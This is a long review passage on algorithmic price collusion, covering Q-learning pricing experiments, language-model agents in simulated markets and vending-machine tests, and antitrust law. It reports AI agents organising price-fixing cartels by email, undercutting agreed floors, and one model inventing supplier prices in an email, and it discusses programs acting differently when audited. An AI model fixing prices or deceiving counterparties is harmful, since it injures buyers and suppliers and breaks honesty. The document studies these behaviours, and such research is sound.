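Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with frozen programs in the 15-price market. Across 2,000 random pairings, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4 percent of the new pairs charged less than the static Nash price. Matching only programs whose original pairs had settled on the same price gave nearly the same index, 0.138.

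Two programs that had both learned to stay at 1.78 whenever both sellers charged 1.78 would also stay there with each other if they started there. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso average that last figure over all 225 possible starting situations, so almost every trial begins somewhere else, and the new partners have no shared way of returning to that price.

Tests with scripted opponents gave a similar result. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each program with a grim-trigger seller, starting from a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77 percent of the programs undercut the seller, which set off permanent punishment, and they never returned to cooperation. Against nine scripted opponents, the programs' average collusion index was 0.155.

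The programs seem to have responded poorly to strangers rather than shrewdly taken advantage of them. Against a seller that always charged the monopoly price, their average index was 0.22, which corresponds to a price of about 1.57. The most profitable one-period price against that seller is 1.66, and because the seller never reacts, the programs had no reason to charge less. A program that had learned to charge 1.78 with its partner may also treat a different cooperative price as a disturbance and drop to the low price it charges in most unfamiliar situations.

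### When cooperation is a convention

From results like these, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso infer that collusion is a convention between a pair of programs, not a strategy that either one has. They also argue that deterrence should belong to the individual agent. But genuine collusion can also be a convention. Many prices and punishments can support collusion in a repeated game, so there is no reason to expect separate training runs to arrive at the same ones. For example, a price war can start when sellers used to a price of 8 meet sellers used to 7.

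The objection explains why genuine collusion might collapse with a new partner, but showing that the collusion was genuine requires evidence from the original pair, such as a best-response calculation. The objection is also weaker when there are few conventions to choose from. In a market with two prices, any two sellers that follow win-stay, lose-shift can cooperate, whoever trained them. If sellers thought to use that strategy stopped cooperating after rematching, the natural conclusion would be that they had not learned it.

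High prices that persist with a new partner are just as ambiguous. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained programs whose only input was their own last price. Those that learned high prices, which happened mainly when costs were high, earned almost the same profits with new partners as with their training partners. But they could not detect a rival's price cut, let alone punish it, so changing partners made little difference.

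Programs that continue to learn may find a new convention. Luo and colleagues tested this over 10,000 rounds, about three months if sellers change prices every 15 minutes. They treated the choice of a trained program and its learning rate as a game between the firms' owners. When both firms had a cost of 1, the owners could reach an equilibrium, where neither would gain by changing its choice, with a profit gain of about 70 percent, even though the programs came from different training runs. In another equilibrium, the owners chose at random among several options, and the profit gain was about 50 percent.

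Collusion largely disappeared when one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8. The lower-cost firm did best with a program that competed. But in a 2020 study, programs that had trained together kept a profit gain of 76 percent when one firm's costs were twice the other's. Training two programs together with the same settings may therefore exaggerate how well they would collude if independent firms chose them.

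### Taking information away

To punish a price cut, a program has to detect it, remember it and give weight to future profit. Researchers can remove any of these conditions and train the programs again. Restraint that depended on punishment should then disappear. If it survives, something else can produce it, as when programs that gave little weight to future profit kept their prices high because of optimistic starting estimates, or when fixed partners kept prices high without seeing each other's prices.

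If restraint disappears when information is removed, the result is harder to interpret, because removing information also changes how well a program learns. In the 15-price market, removing the memory of last period's prices reduces the number of estimates from 3,375 to 15. With the same exploration schedule, the program tries each remaining option at random 225 times as often. It may then compete because it has learned the market better, whether or not punishment was holding prices up before. Reducing patience also lowered the profit gain in 2020, even though it leaves the number of estimates unchanged. Better learning from having fewer estimates therefore can't fully explain why those programs competed when collusion was impossible.

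Seredyński and Tsaousoglou removed most of their electricity bidders' memory and most of the weight the bidders gave to future profit. They expected lower bids, but the bids did not fall consistently. In the two low-demand versions, the bidders stopped responding to a forced deviation. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count this as support for collusion, but a program with hardly any memory cannot respond to a past deviation, whatever kept its bids high before. The high bids that remained are more informative, because they show that the programs could bid high without punishment. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute these bids partly to the limits of the network, though programs that had failed to find a better bid would produce the same result.

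### Programs that punish themselves

Courthoud tested two programs that could not observe each other's prices, so neither could punish the other for a price cut. Each observed only its own last price, in a market with five prices and closer substitutes than in the 2020 experiment. Over 100 runs, their average price was closer to the monopoly price than to the static Nash price. When Courthoud forced one program to cut its price, the other did not react, but the program that had made the cut lowered its price further in the next periods before returning to its usual price. It gained from the initial cut and then lost profit by punishing itself.

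The seller in the earlier example, which sells at cost after a low price, makes this mistake. The program's estimate of the value of a price cut includes what it expects to earn afterwards. If its table leads it to charge an even lower price next, that estimate will be low. To correct it, the program would have to cut its price and then try something other than the self-punishing price in the next period. Late in training, both steps depend on random exploration, so the program will hardly ever take them in succession.

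The high prices are better described as spurious collusion. Courthoud argues that this behaviour fits Harrington's definition of collusion because it includes a reward and a punishment, but that definition concerns how firms treat their rivals, and here the rival's strategy plays no part in the punishment. The program could keep its price low indefinitely without retaliation, and when Courthoud retrained one program against the other, it did find a more profitable strategy. The high prices are also a reason not to clear a pricing program of suspicion just because it has no data on its rivals.

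The 2020 programs may have behaved similarly, since a program forced to cut its price also charged a low price in the next period, before it could observe any reaction. Calvano and colleagues suggest that it was anticipating the punishment, which would make sense if the rival was about to lower its price. To measure how much of the loss came from the program's own later pricing, a researcher could hold the rival's price steady after the cut and let only the deviating program respond.

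### Checking the software and the reward

These tests are of little use if the agent's actions do not reach the market or if the code rewards the wrong thing. An investigator can enter a price cut by hand and check that sales change, or put a bot in front of a motionless target and check that the game counts the kill. The investigator can also recalculate the rewards from a log of prices and sales to check that the program received the right numbers. If agents start competing again after a restart, a counter or a stored value may have gone wrong.

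Calculating the best response twice, once with the reward in the code and once with the intended one, helps when the reward is faulty. The bot that loses points for using ammunition and gets none for kills could improve only under the intended reward. A bot that could improve under both has also failed to learn.

The table below compares the explanations. "Too little exploration" refers to agents stuck with outdated estimates, and "coupled learning" to agents without memory whose estimates move together. A question mark means the result could go either way or would not distinguish learned punishment from at least one other explanation.

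| Test | Learned punishment | Too little exploration | Coupled learning | No reason to compete | Broken software or reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force one agent to compete, with learning off | Others respond and the deviation loses (?) | Deviation often pays, but a default response can make it lose (?) | No response, and the deviation pays | Deviation does not pay (?) | Deviation may not register, or may earn the wrong reward |
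| Calculate the best response to frozen partners | No gain (?) | Gain | Gain | No gain (?) | With a faulty reward, a gain only under the intended one |
| Let all agents best-respond in turn | Early gains, then lower profits (?) | Early gains, then lower profits (?) | Early gains, then lower profits (?) | No such pattern | No such pattern under the coded reward |
| Give a frozen agent a new partner | Restraint survives if conventions match (?) | Restraint survives if agents ignore their partners (?) | Depends on when learning stopped (?) | Restraint survives (?) | Restraint survives (?) |
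| Retrain without memory or sight of rivals | Competition returns, perhaps because learning is easier (?) | Restraint can remain | Restraint can remain | Restraint remains | Fault remains |
| Retrain without patience | Competition returns | Restraint can remain | Restraint can remain | Usually no change (?) | Fault remains |
| Keep exploration on | Restraint returns after disturbances (?) | Agents find better actions and leave the old ones | Restraint returns after spells of competition (?) | No lasting change (?) | Fault remains |
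| Recalculate rewards and enter actions by hand | No error | No error | No error | No error | Error appears |

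## Agreements and price-fixing among language-model agents

A Q-learning program learns what a price cut earns by trying one. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about discounts, cartels and price wars before it sets its first price, and it can start without any training in the market. It can also keep written notes and, if the software allows it, send messages to its rivals.

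With language-model agents, there are more possible reasons for restraint. An agent may keep its price high because it has worked out that a cut would bring retaliation, but it may also be following a habit from its training, reacting to a phrase in its prompt, or misjudging what would earn more. Researchers could check every situation in a table of 225, but they cannot do so for these agents, because each situation now includes a long price history and the agent's own notes. They can, however, read and change what the agent writes.

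### Two prompts, two price levels

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests language models as price-setters in the two-firm logit market of Calvano et al. (2020), where the static Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The researchers first had five models each set prices without competitors. Only GPT-4 found the most profitable price, and it did so in all three runs, so they chose it for the main experiment.

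Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each agent received its cost, the prices from the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written the period before. The prompt told the agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion, describe demand or reveal that the competitor was also a program. The agents could not send messages.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts over 21 runs each. Both told the agent to explore different strategies. Prompt 1 added that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability." Prompt 2 suggested trying risky or aggressive options and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold." Prices ended above the static Nash level with both prompts. The average was 1.69 with prompt 2, and prices were substantially higher with prompt 1, sometimes exceeding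 the monopoly price. Good planning can't explain prices above the monopoly price, because both firms would earn more by lowering them.

The hint about lower prices gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked new agents whether undercutting a competitor typically leads to more sales, the agents answered yes in all 20 trials with each prompt. The prompts may instead have changed how much the agents explored. In their plans, agents given prompt 2 wrote more often about exploring and undercutting, while those given prompt 1 wrote more often about keeping prices where they were. An agent that avoids anything that might hurt profit may never discover what a price cut earns, so some of the difference could come from too little exploration.

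Wording mattered even more in an auction where two bidders valued the item equally. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5 percent of the item's value with a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6 percent with a reminder that higher bids win more often. The payoff rules were identical in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

Fish and colleagues also changed prompt 2 to say that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later." The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. This is a much weaker version of the test in which researchers remove a program's patience, because a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers to be paid sooner, and collusion is easily feasible at that level.

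Like GPT-4, the newer GPT-5.2 set high prices. When Fish and colleagues ran it with prompt 1 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79 and the profit gain was about 43 percent.

### Fear of a price war

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues split their plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from agents given prompt 1.

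They then tested whether such sentences affect prices. They reset each run to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price averaged 0.039 higher than in the original run, about 9 percent of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. In a second set of trials, sentences that recommended undercutting lowered the price by 0.038.

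The comparison between the two sets is the most informative because the researchers erased the insights in both, and erasing them could itself have changed the price. Prices still differed by 0.077, so the agents' notes clearly influence what they charge. It is less clear how much fear of price wars contributed to prices in the original runs, where fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned one. The implanted fear raised prices by only 0.020 with prompt 1, compared with 0.058 with prompt 2. Fish and colleagues infer that agents with prompt 1 were already inclined to avoid price wars, even when they did not write about them. If those agents were already charging more, they also had less room to raise their prices.

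An agent may fear retaliation that would never come, so Fish and colleagues also measured how agents responded to one another. When a rival's price fell by 0.10, an agent's price fell in the next period by an average of about 0.010 with prompt 1 and 0.002 with prompt 2. Fish and colleagues read this as a sign that agents rewarded and punished each other, more strongly with prompt 1.

However, ordinary competition would produce a larger response. In this market, a rival's cut of 0.10 lowers the best one-period reply by about 0.04. Even including the fading effects in later periods, the response with prompt 1 is only about 0.02. This response would not count as punishment under Arslan and colleagues' correction. These are averages over ordinary price movements, though, so the agents might still respond harshly to a large cut.

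Fish and colleagues also paired agents with different prompts. The agent with prompt 2 charged less and earned more than its rival. The agent with prompt 1 charged less than it did against another agent with prompt 1, so it responded to the competition, but not enough to eliminate its rival's advantage.

### Different models, different habits

Real competitors may use models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested such mixtures in September 2026 by expanding the logit market to four firms, which lowers the static Nash price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, at its lowest reasoning level, with a shortened version of prompt 1. The agents saw the last 20 periods and could not communicate. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 periods per run.

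The table covers markets in which all four firms used the same model. The opening prices and the share of notes that mention a price war also include that model's agents in mixed markets.

| Model | Average opening price | Average final price | Profit gain | Runs that settled | Notes that mention a price war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 | 25.6% |
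| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 | 52.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 | 2.62 | −15% | None | 4.4% |

Some of this behaviour came from the models' default opening prices. Every Gemini agent opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly 2.50, before receiving any information about demand or their rivals. Prices usually fell from there and settled within about 30 periods, so the opening prices affected the final market price.

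The notes do not support a simple link between fear of price wars and high prices. Claude agents rarely mentioned price wars and had the highest profit gain. DeepSeek agents mentioned them in more than half of their notes and charged the lowest prices. About half of the DeepSeek markets settled near the static Nash price after the agents repeatedly undercut each other by one cent, while the others settled at prices between 1.6 and 2.2. In both groups, the agents called the result tacit collusion.

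In 14 of GPT-5 nano's 20 markets, prices drifted to between about 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many customers bought nothing. The resulting negative profit gain could be mistaken for a sign of fierce competition. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other firms' prices. Prices set this way can drift up or down, and in two of the markets they ended below cost.

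The Claude and Gemini markets look more like cartels, but once prices had settled, the firms did not reliably retaliate against undercutting. In the first 30 periods, both models cut their prices after about half of new undercuts. Later, Gemini did so 22 percent of the time and Claude 18 percent. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The DeepSeek firms earned more than the Gemini firms, and the difference was 28 percent of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit. Gemini therefore did not deter small undercuts, but we can infer little from this about how it would respond to a much larger one.

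Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets with two Claude and two Gemini firms had the highest profit gain, 92 percent, while markets with one firm of each model had only 2 percent. Unlike the Q-learning programs that researchers rematched, these agents had not trained together, so losing a shared convention can't explain the 2 percent figure.

### Firms frozen at an unprofitable price

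In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at the opening level of 3.00 throughout. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium in which no firm had a reason to deviate.

They were badly wrong. At 3.00, each firm earned about 0.034 per period, but would have earned 0.082 if all four had charged the static Nash price. A firm that cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.54, or 16 times as much. A threat to return to the static Nash price couldn't explain their restraint, because carrying it out would have more than doubled their profits. This is the closest documented case to the motionless Quake III bots, because the agents had stopped doing anything and described this in their notes as cooperation.

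Software can also hide an agent's failure by making its price look stable. When Lee's program could not read an agent's reply, it kept that firm's previous price. This happened only 64 times in 176,000 replies, too few to affect the results. But in the monopoly tests by Fish and colleagues, an older model, Claude 2.1, refused to continue in two of three runs over concerns about price manipulation. Their software stopped those runs. Under Lee's rule, an agent that refused every request would appear to hold its price steady for the whole run.

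### Fixed partners without training

Arslan and colleagues, who found that fixed partners raised Q-learners' prices, also ran an exploratory extension with language models that had no training in the market. They gave each model a record of its past rounds and either kept the same pairs together or changed them every round. When the prompt left out the rival's price, fixed partners raised profits for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 in all 16 sets of runs. The results were inconsistent when the prompt included the rival's price.

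The effect of fixed partners cannot come from the coupling of two tables of estimates, because the models' weights never changed. But the records in the prompts might play a similar role, since partners that stay together accumulate records of the same rounds. When Arslan and colleagues limited the older rounds in each agent's record to those played with its current partner, the effect for the smaller Qwen model was about half as large.

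Two other models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, charged high prices whether or not their partners changed. That fits a general habit of charging high prices better than cooperation that depends on a particular partner.

### Cartels among vending machines

Unlike these agents, the models in Vending-Bench Arena can make agreements in words, because they can email one another. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, designed this simulation, in which models run competing vending machines at the same location for a year with the goal of making as much money as possible.

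An agreement can change prices there. Futurism reported in February 2026 that the price of water rose to $3 under a cartel organised by Claude Opus 4.6. Later models have varied widely, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Date of the test report | Price-fixing |
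|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May and June 2026 | Less than earlier Claude models; accepted proposals; cartels in 4 of 12 runs of other business simulations |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | Never accepted a proposal in five Arena runs |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Started every cartel in the same five Arena runs; cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
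| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Considered and rejected collusion about 30 times; never took part |
| GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | Did not collude |

These results are hard to compare because the models faced different rivals and the samples are small. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least as large as that between 9 out of 12 and 4 out of 12 would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. After adjusting for this, Andon Labs found that Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

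No cartels appeared in September, but the models may still have priced above the competitive level. In experiments by Fish and colleagues and by Lee, agents reached high prices without any agreement, so ruling this out would require comparing the vending machines' prices with a competitive benchmark.

It is also unclear whether the models would behave this way in a real business. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs discussed models that recognise they are in a simulation. Such models may treat real customers the same way, or they may act this way only when they believe nobody can get hurt.

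### A price floor that lasted until the first sale

In the July 2026 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed under human names. Each knew that the others were AI models, but not which ones. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

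*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the same account, describes what followed. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol to the simulated management, because the price cut was competition, not fraud. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty for Opus. Management never intervened in any dispute.

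Proposing the floor was a way for Sol to compete. Suppose the three machines charged $2.15 and shared the customers equally. Each would earn $0.65 on a third of the sales, or about $0.22 per bottle sold in the market. If all the customers went to the cheapest machine, Sol could undercut the others by a cent and earn $0.64 on every bottle sold. It could gain this much only because the others kept their prices at the floor it had proposed.

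Yet from the prices alone, the cartel would seem to be working. When Sol and Opus both charged $2.14, they were breaking the agreement, but their prices were one cent below the agreed floor and well above cost. A stated agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for agents to actually cooperate, since some agents in the experiments without messages kept prices high with no agreement, and Sol undercut its agreement at once.

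Opus 5 was hardly more reliable. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. These counts do not show which model was least trustworthy, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break.

### Messages and reasoning as evidence

Messages can reveal that agents tried to fix prices even when they failed, and private notes can reveal why an agent chose a price. Price data can't show either directly. For example, GPT-5 nano's plans suggest that it was following its rivals without calculating its profit, which would be hard to infer from the prices alone.

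But agents also use messages strategically. In September, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous one had charged $0.95 for a can of Coca-Cola. Andon Labs compared the prices listed in that email with the real ones and found that every figure was between 78 and 80 percent of what Opus had paid. Opus's private reasoning showed that it had divided the real prices by 1.2 and multiplied the result by 0.95. The email alone would have been misleading, but reading it alongside the reasoning and purchase records exposed the lie. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented one.

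Private reasoning can mislead too. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation," but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization." Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but still proposed price floors and ways to divide up products. An early refusal is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do later. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no, although agents based on GPT-4 had charged prices close to the monopoly level.

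A model may also write a plausible explanation that does not reflect the computation behind its choice. Lee cites earlier research showing this, and therefore treats the agents' notes as descriptions, not as evidence of what caused their prices. The frozen Gemini markets are a good reason for this caution.

Changing the text is a better test than reading it. The sentences that Fish and colleagues inserted changed prices, so notes of that kind can affect conduct. Prompt changes can also be informative, even when they fail to change conduct. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that language-model firms can divide up markets without communicating. According to Lee, forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it in the paper's experiments, but outside enforcement did.

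Erasing all of an agent's notes is a less reliable test because it can also make the agent worse at its job. When Fish and colleagues erased both the plans and the insights after every period, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in 6 of 12 runs, compared with all 12 when it kept its notes. It found the price in 11 runs when they erased only the plans and in all 12 when they erased only the insights. Removing one type of note at a time, or replacing the notes with neutral ones, would therefore be safer.

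A test that forces a price cut also needs changes for language models, because they keep adapting through the price history and their notes even after training is switched off. Researchers would have to copy the history and notes into two versions of the market, force a cut in only one, and repeat the comparison many times because the models' answers vary at random. In Vending-Bench Arena, they could run this test on one machine's price with and without email. If the rivals made the cut unprofitable only when they could email one another, the messages would be helping to keep prices high.

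## Evidence from real markets and the standard of competition law

Researchers studying a real market usually have little more than the prices, whereas in a simulation they can freeze a pricing program, force it to cut its price and calculate what perfect play would earn. Firms keep their pricing software secret and rarely announce when they start using it, and outsiders cannot make a firm cut its price as an experiment. Firms also choose whether to adopt such software, so adopters may differ from other firms in other ways that affect prices. Assad, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion: Economic research and policy implications*, add that even proof that software raised prices would not reveal the strategies behind the rise. The software may have learned to punish price cuts, or it may just have become better at estimating demand.

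### Petrol stations in Germany

Four members of that group, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, used frequent price readings from German petrol stations to work out when each station had adopted pricing software. They then used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to separate the effect of the software from a station's reasons for adopting it. They report that prices and margins rose only at stations with local competitors and, where two stations competed, only if both adopted the software.

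Better demand estimates are therefore an unlikely explanation, because a station without competitors would profit from them too. The software seems to have weakened competition, but the pattern fits several mechanisms. Punishment deters price cuts on both sides only if both sellers punish. Two programs that explore too little can get stuck at a high price together, but a competent manager would undercut a program that was stuck there. Coupled learning also needs two learners. At least one company advertised its software to several German stations and brands, so some competing stations may have had the same supplier.

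A pricing fault could help separate these explanations. If one station charged too little for a day because of a fault, the other station's response would serve as a forced-deviation test, though a less clean one than in a simulation because both programs might still be learning.

### Higher prices from faster software

Software can also raise prices without collusion or failed learning, simply because one firm can change its prices faster than another. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) builds on work from 2023 which found that some large online retailers update prices once a week and others several times an hour.

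Suppose that, in the logit market from the pricing experiments, firm 1 sets its price once a week, while firm 2 immediately makes its best one-period reply. Firm 1 knows that firm 2 will follow any price cut, so a cut would win it few customers. Its best price is about 1.64, and firm 2 replies with about 1.54. They earn 0.237 and 0.295, compared with 0.223 each at the static Nash price of 1.47. Firm 2 isn't punishing firm 1, and neither firm could earn more by changing its price, given how firm 2 responds.

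The fast firm can raise prices further by committing to a rule. Suppose it can react after a quarter of the week. It charges the monopoly price of 1.92 as long as the slow firm does, but answers any other price with its best reply for the rest of the week. The slow firm earns 0.3375 if it complies. If it undercuts, it earns at most 0.4117 for the first quarter of the week and at most 0.237 for the remainder, an average of no more than 0.281. The slow firm therefore keeps its price high even if it cares only about this week's profit, a condition under which ordinary collusion would be impossible. The rule works only if the fast firm cannot easily change it, because once the slow firm has chosen 1.92, the fast firm would earn more by cutting its own price to 1.66.

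Brown and MacKay call this coercion. They show that the fast firm can earn more than its share of a cartel's profit, and that buyers can end up worse off than under collusion. If researchers forced the slow firm to cut its price, they would see the same retaliation as in a cartel, although only one firm has a strategy of rewarding and punishing.

According to Brown and MacKay's summary, a 2024 study by Musolff found that independent sellers on Amazon stick to pricing rules to some degree, including rules that undercut a rival and then reset to a higher price. Suppose two sellers undercut each other by 10 cents at a time, from $15 down to $11, then one returns to $15 and the other follows. The average price is about $13 even though the sellers spend nearly all their time undercutting each other, so frequent price cuts are weak evidence that a market is competitive.

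Unequal speed does not easily explain the German results, because one fast station should then have been enough to raise margins. But Brown and MacKay's 2023 work also found that prices stay above the competitive level when both firms commit to rules that depend on the other's price, which fits the rise in margins when both stations adopted. They also cite a 2025 study by Byrne and colleagues of a petrol retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer track its rivals' prices quickly. The study found that differences in pricing frequency raise prices.

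### What makes collusion unlawful

Competition law does not generally forbid high prices. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements to restrain competition, and the courts describe an agreement as a "meeting of minds." Harrington explains that, in practice, the courts want evidence that the firms communicated. Communication can lead firms to adopt collusive strategies, which raise prices, but only the communication is illegal. European Union law prohibits "agreements" and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and the EU's General Court has required a "concurrence of wills."

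Courts focus on communication because they cannot observe a manager's strategy. Suppose one petrol station raises its price and its rival follows. The first may have been inviting the second to collude, or both may be paying more for fuel. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, also asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without considering its competitors' likely reactions.

Harrington concludes that learned punishment is lawful in the United States. Managers who independently bought learning programs, without foreseeing that the programs would collude, have not agreed to anything, and a court is unlikely to accept that the programs themselves had a meeting of minds. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2026) describes a similar gap in European law. The law prohibits coordination between firms, but programs can collude tacitly without human involvement. A learning failure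 is even further from an agreement, because neither program's restraint depends on what the other would do.

In Harrington's view, programs would break the law if they coordinated through messages that had nothing to do with ordinary competition. In the vending-machine simulations, language models proposed price floors by email, which is much closer to what courts look for than anything the Q-learning programs did.

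A shared pricing service is also different, because competitors can use it to exchange information or follow the same recommendations. But in a 2017 statement that Harrington quotes, the US Justice Department said that firms that unknowingly bought identical pricing software would have reached no agreement. Firms that know they are coordinating through a supplier are in a weaker legal position.

### RealPage and the new laws

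RealPage sells software that landlords use to set rents. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued the company and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. The Justice Department also sued in 2024, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. It did not allege that the programs had learned to collude by themselves.

The renters' case ended in a settlement, which a federal court in Tennessee approved in a filing of 15 October 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The fund is $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants agreed to change their business practices but denied wrongdoing. The outcome may make landlords more careful, but because the court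 did not decide who was right, it gives other courts no ruling on when a shared algorithm amounts to an agreement.

Other cases could still produce one. RealPage also settled with the federal government and argues that the settlement disposes of claims by a group of states. The states disagree, as Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports. The District of Columbia has its own case against RealPage and several landlords, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge has cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027.

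Legislators have gone beyond the traditional rules. California (AB 325) and New York enacted laws on pricing algorithms in 2025, and a bill introduced in the US Senate that January would create federal rules. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) criticizes such measures for trying to suppress the exchange of information between algorithms. It proves that in some games, programs that make full use of their own results inevitably end up making choices that carry valuable information about what the others are doing. A rule against all such information would therefore also prohibit programs that learn to compete.

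The proof uses games built to be difficult, as Hartline and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise in real markets. The proof is an argument against a blanket ban, but a much weaker one against stopping landlords from pooling confidential rents. Hartline and colleagues themselves recommend closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of data that combine competitors' sensitive information.

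### Testing the program

An investigator can examine a program in a way that a court can't examine a manager's thoughts. Harrington therefore proposes banning pricing algorithms that reward and punish rivals in ways that support high prices, whether or not the firms communicated. He suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the ban in the United States under its power to act against "unfair methods of competition."

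An investigator could read the strategy directly from a Q-learning table. For a neural network, the investigator would have to input different market conditions and record the prices the network sets. To find out how the network responds to rivals, the investigator should vary only the rivals' past prices, then repeat the test for a representative range of costs and demand.

The hard part is deciding which responses to ban, since ordinary competitors also lower their prices after a rival's cut. Harrington suggests training many programs in simulated markets, identifying properties that appear with high prices but not with competitive ones, and then checking that banning those properties lowers prices. A good test would have a high likelihood ratio, which is

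(probability of flagging a collusive program) / (probability of flagging a competitive program).

Suppose a test flags 80 percent of collusive programs and 10 percent of competitive ones, a ratio of 8. If only one program in 20 is collusive, about 70 percent of the flagged programs will still be competitive.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) offers candidates for such properties. An auditor records what the firms' frozen programs would charge in each situation and draws the results as a graph. Each point is a situation, such as last period's pair of prices, and an arrow leads from it to the next one. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure how many arrows lead into the attractor, where play settles, and how often the shortest routes between other points pass through it. In programs trained by Q-learning, both measures were strongly correlated with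 a profit-based index of collusion.

Many arrows into the attractor don't prove punishment, because two inflexible sellers would produce them too. The graph is more useful as a complete record of the strategies, from which an auditor can calculate best responses.

Programs can also change between the suspicious period and the test, and they might behave differently when they are being tested. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) illustrates the second danger with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A program that ignores its rivals would pass even a perfect test for punishment, however high its prices.

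### Testing the prices

Hartline and colleagues would leave the program alone and examine its record of prices and sales. Their audit measures the seller's internal regret, which they call calibrated regret: how much more it would have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. If pₜ is the price in round t, and uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round, then

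R = max over σ of (1/T) · Σ [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ],

where T is the number of rounds and σ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each price.

For example, suppose a seller charges 10 in 60 of 100 rounds and earns 3 each time. It charges 8 in the other 40 and earns 4. If it had charged 9 whenever it charged 10, it would have earned 5 in those rounds, and no replacement for 8 would have done better. Its calibrated regret is

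0.6 × (5 − 3) + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 per round.

A seller may need time to learn, so the audit doesn't require zero regret at once, but average regret should approach zero as the record gets longer. If this happens for all sellers, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-period game. This is a more general form of Nash equilibrium in which sellers may respond to common signals, such as the day of the week.

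The audit can detect spurious collusion. The two memoryless sellers stuck at 1.80 each earn 0.40, but either could earn 0.73 by cutting its price to 1.73, so each has a regret of at least 0.33. The audit can also detect genuine collusion, because it holds rivals' actual prices fixed and ignores any later retaliation. Two firms at the monopoly price in the logit market each have a regret of 0.0742, the one-period gain from the best price cut. They can't defend the high price by arguing that a cut would start a price war, since Hartline and colleagues regard equilibria that depend on such threats as collusive.

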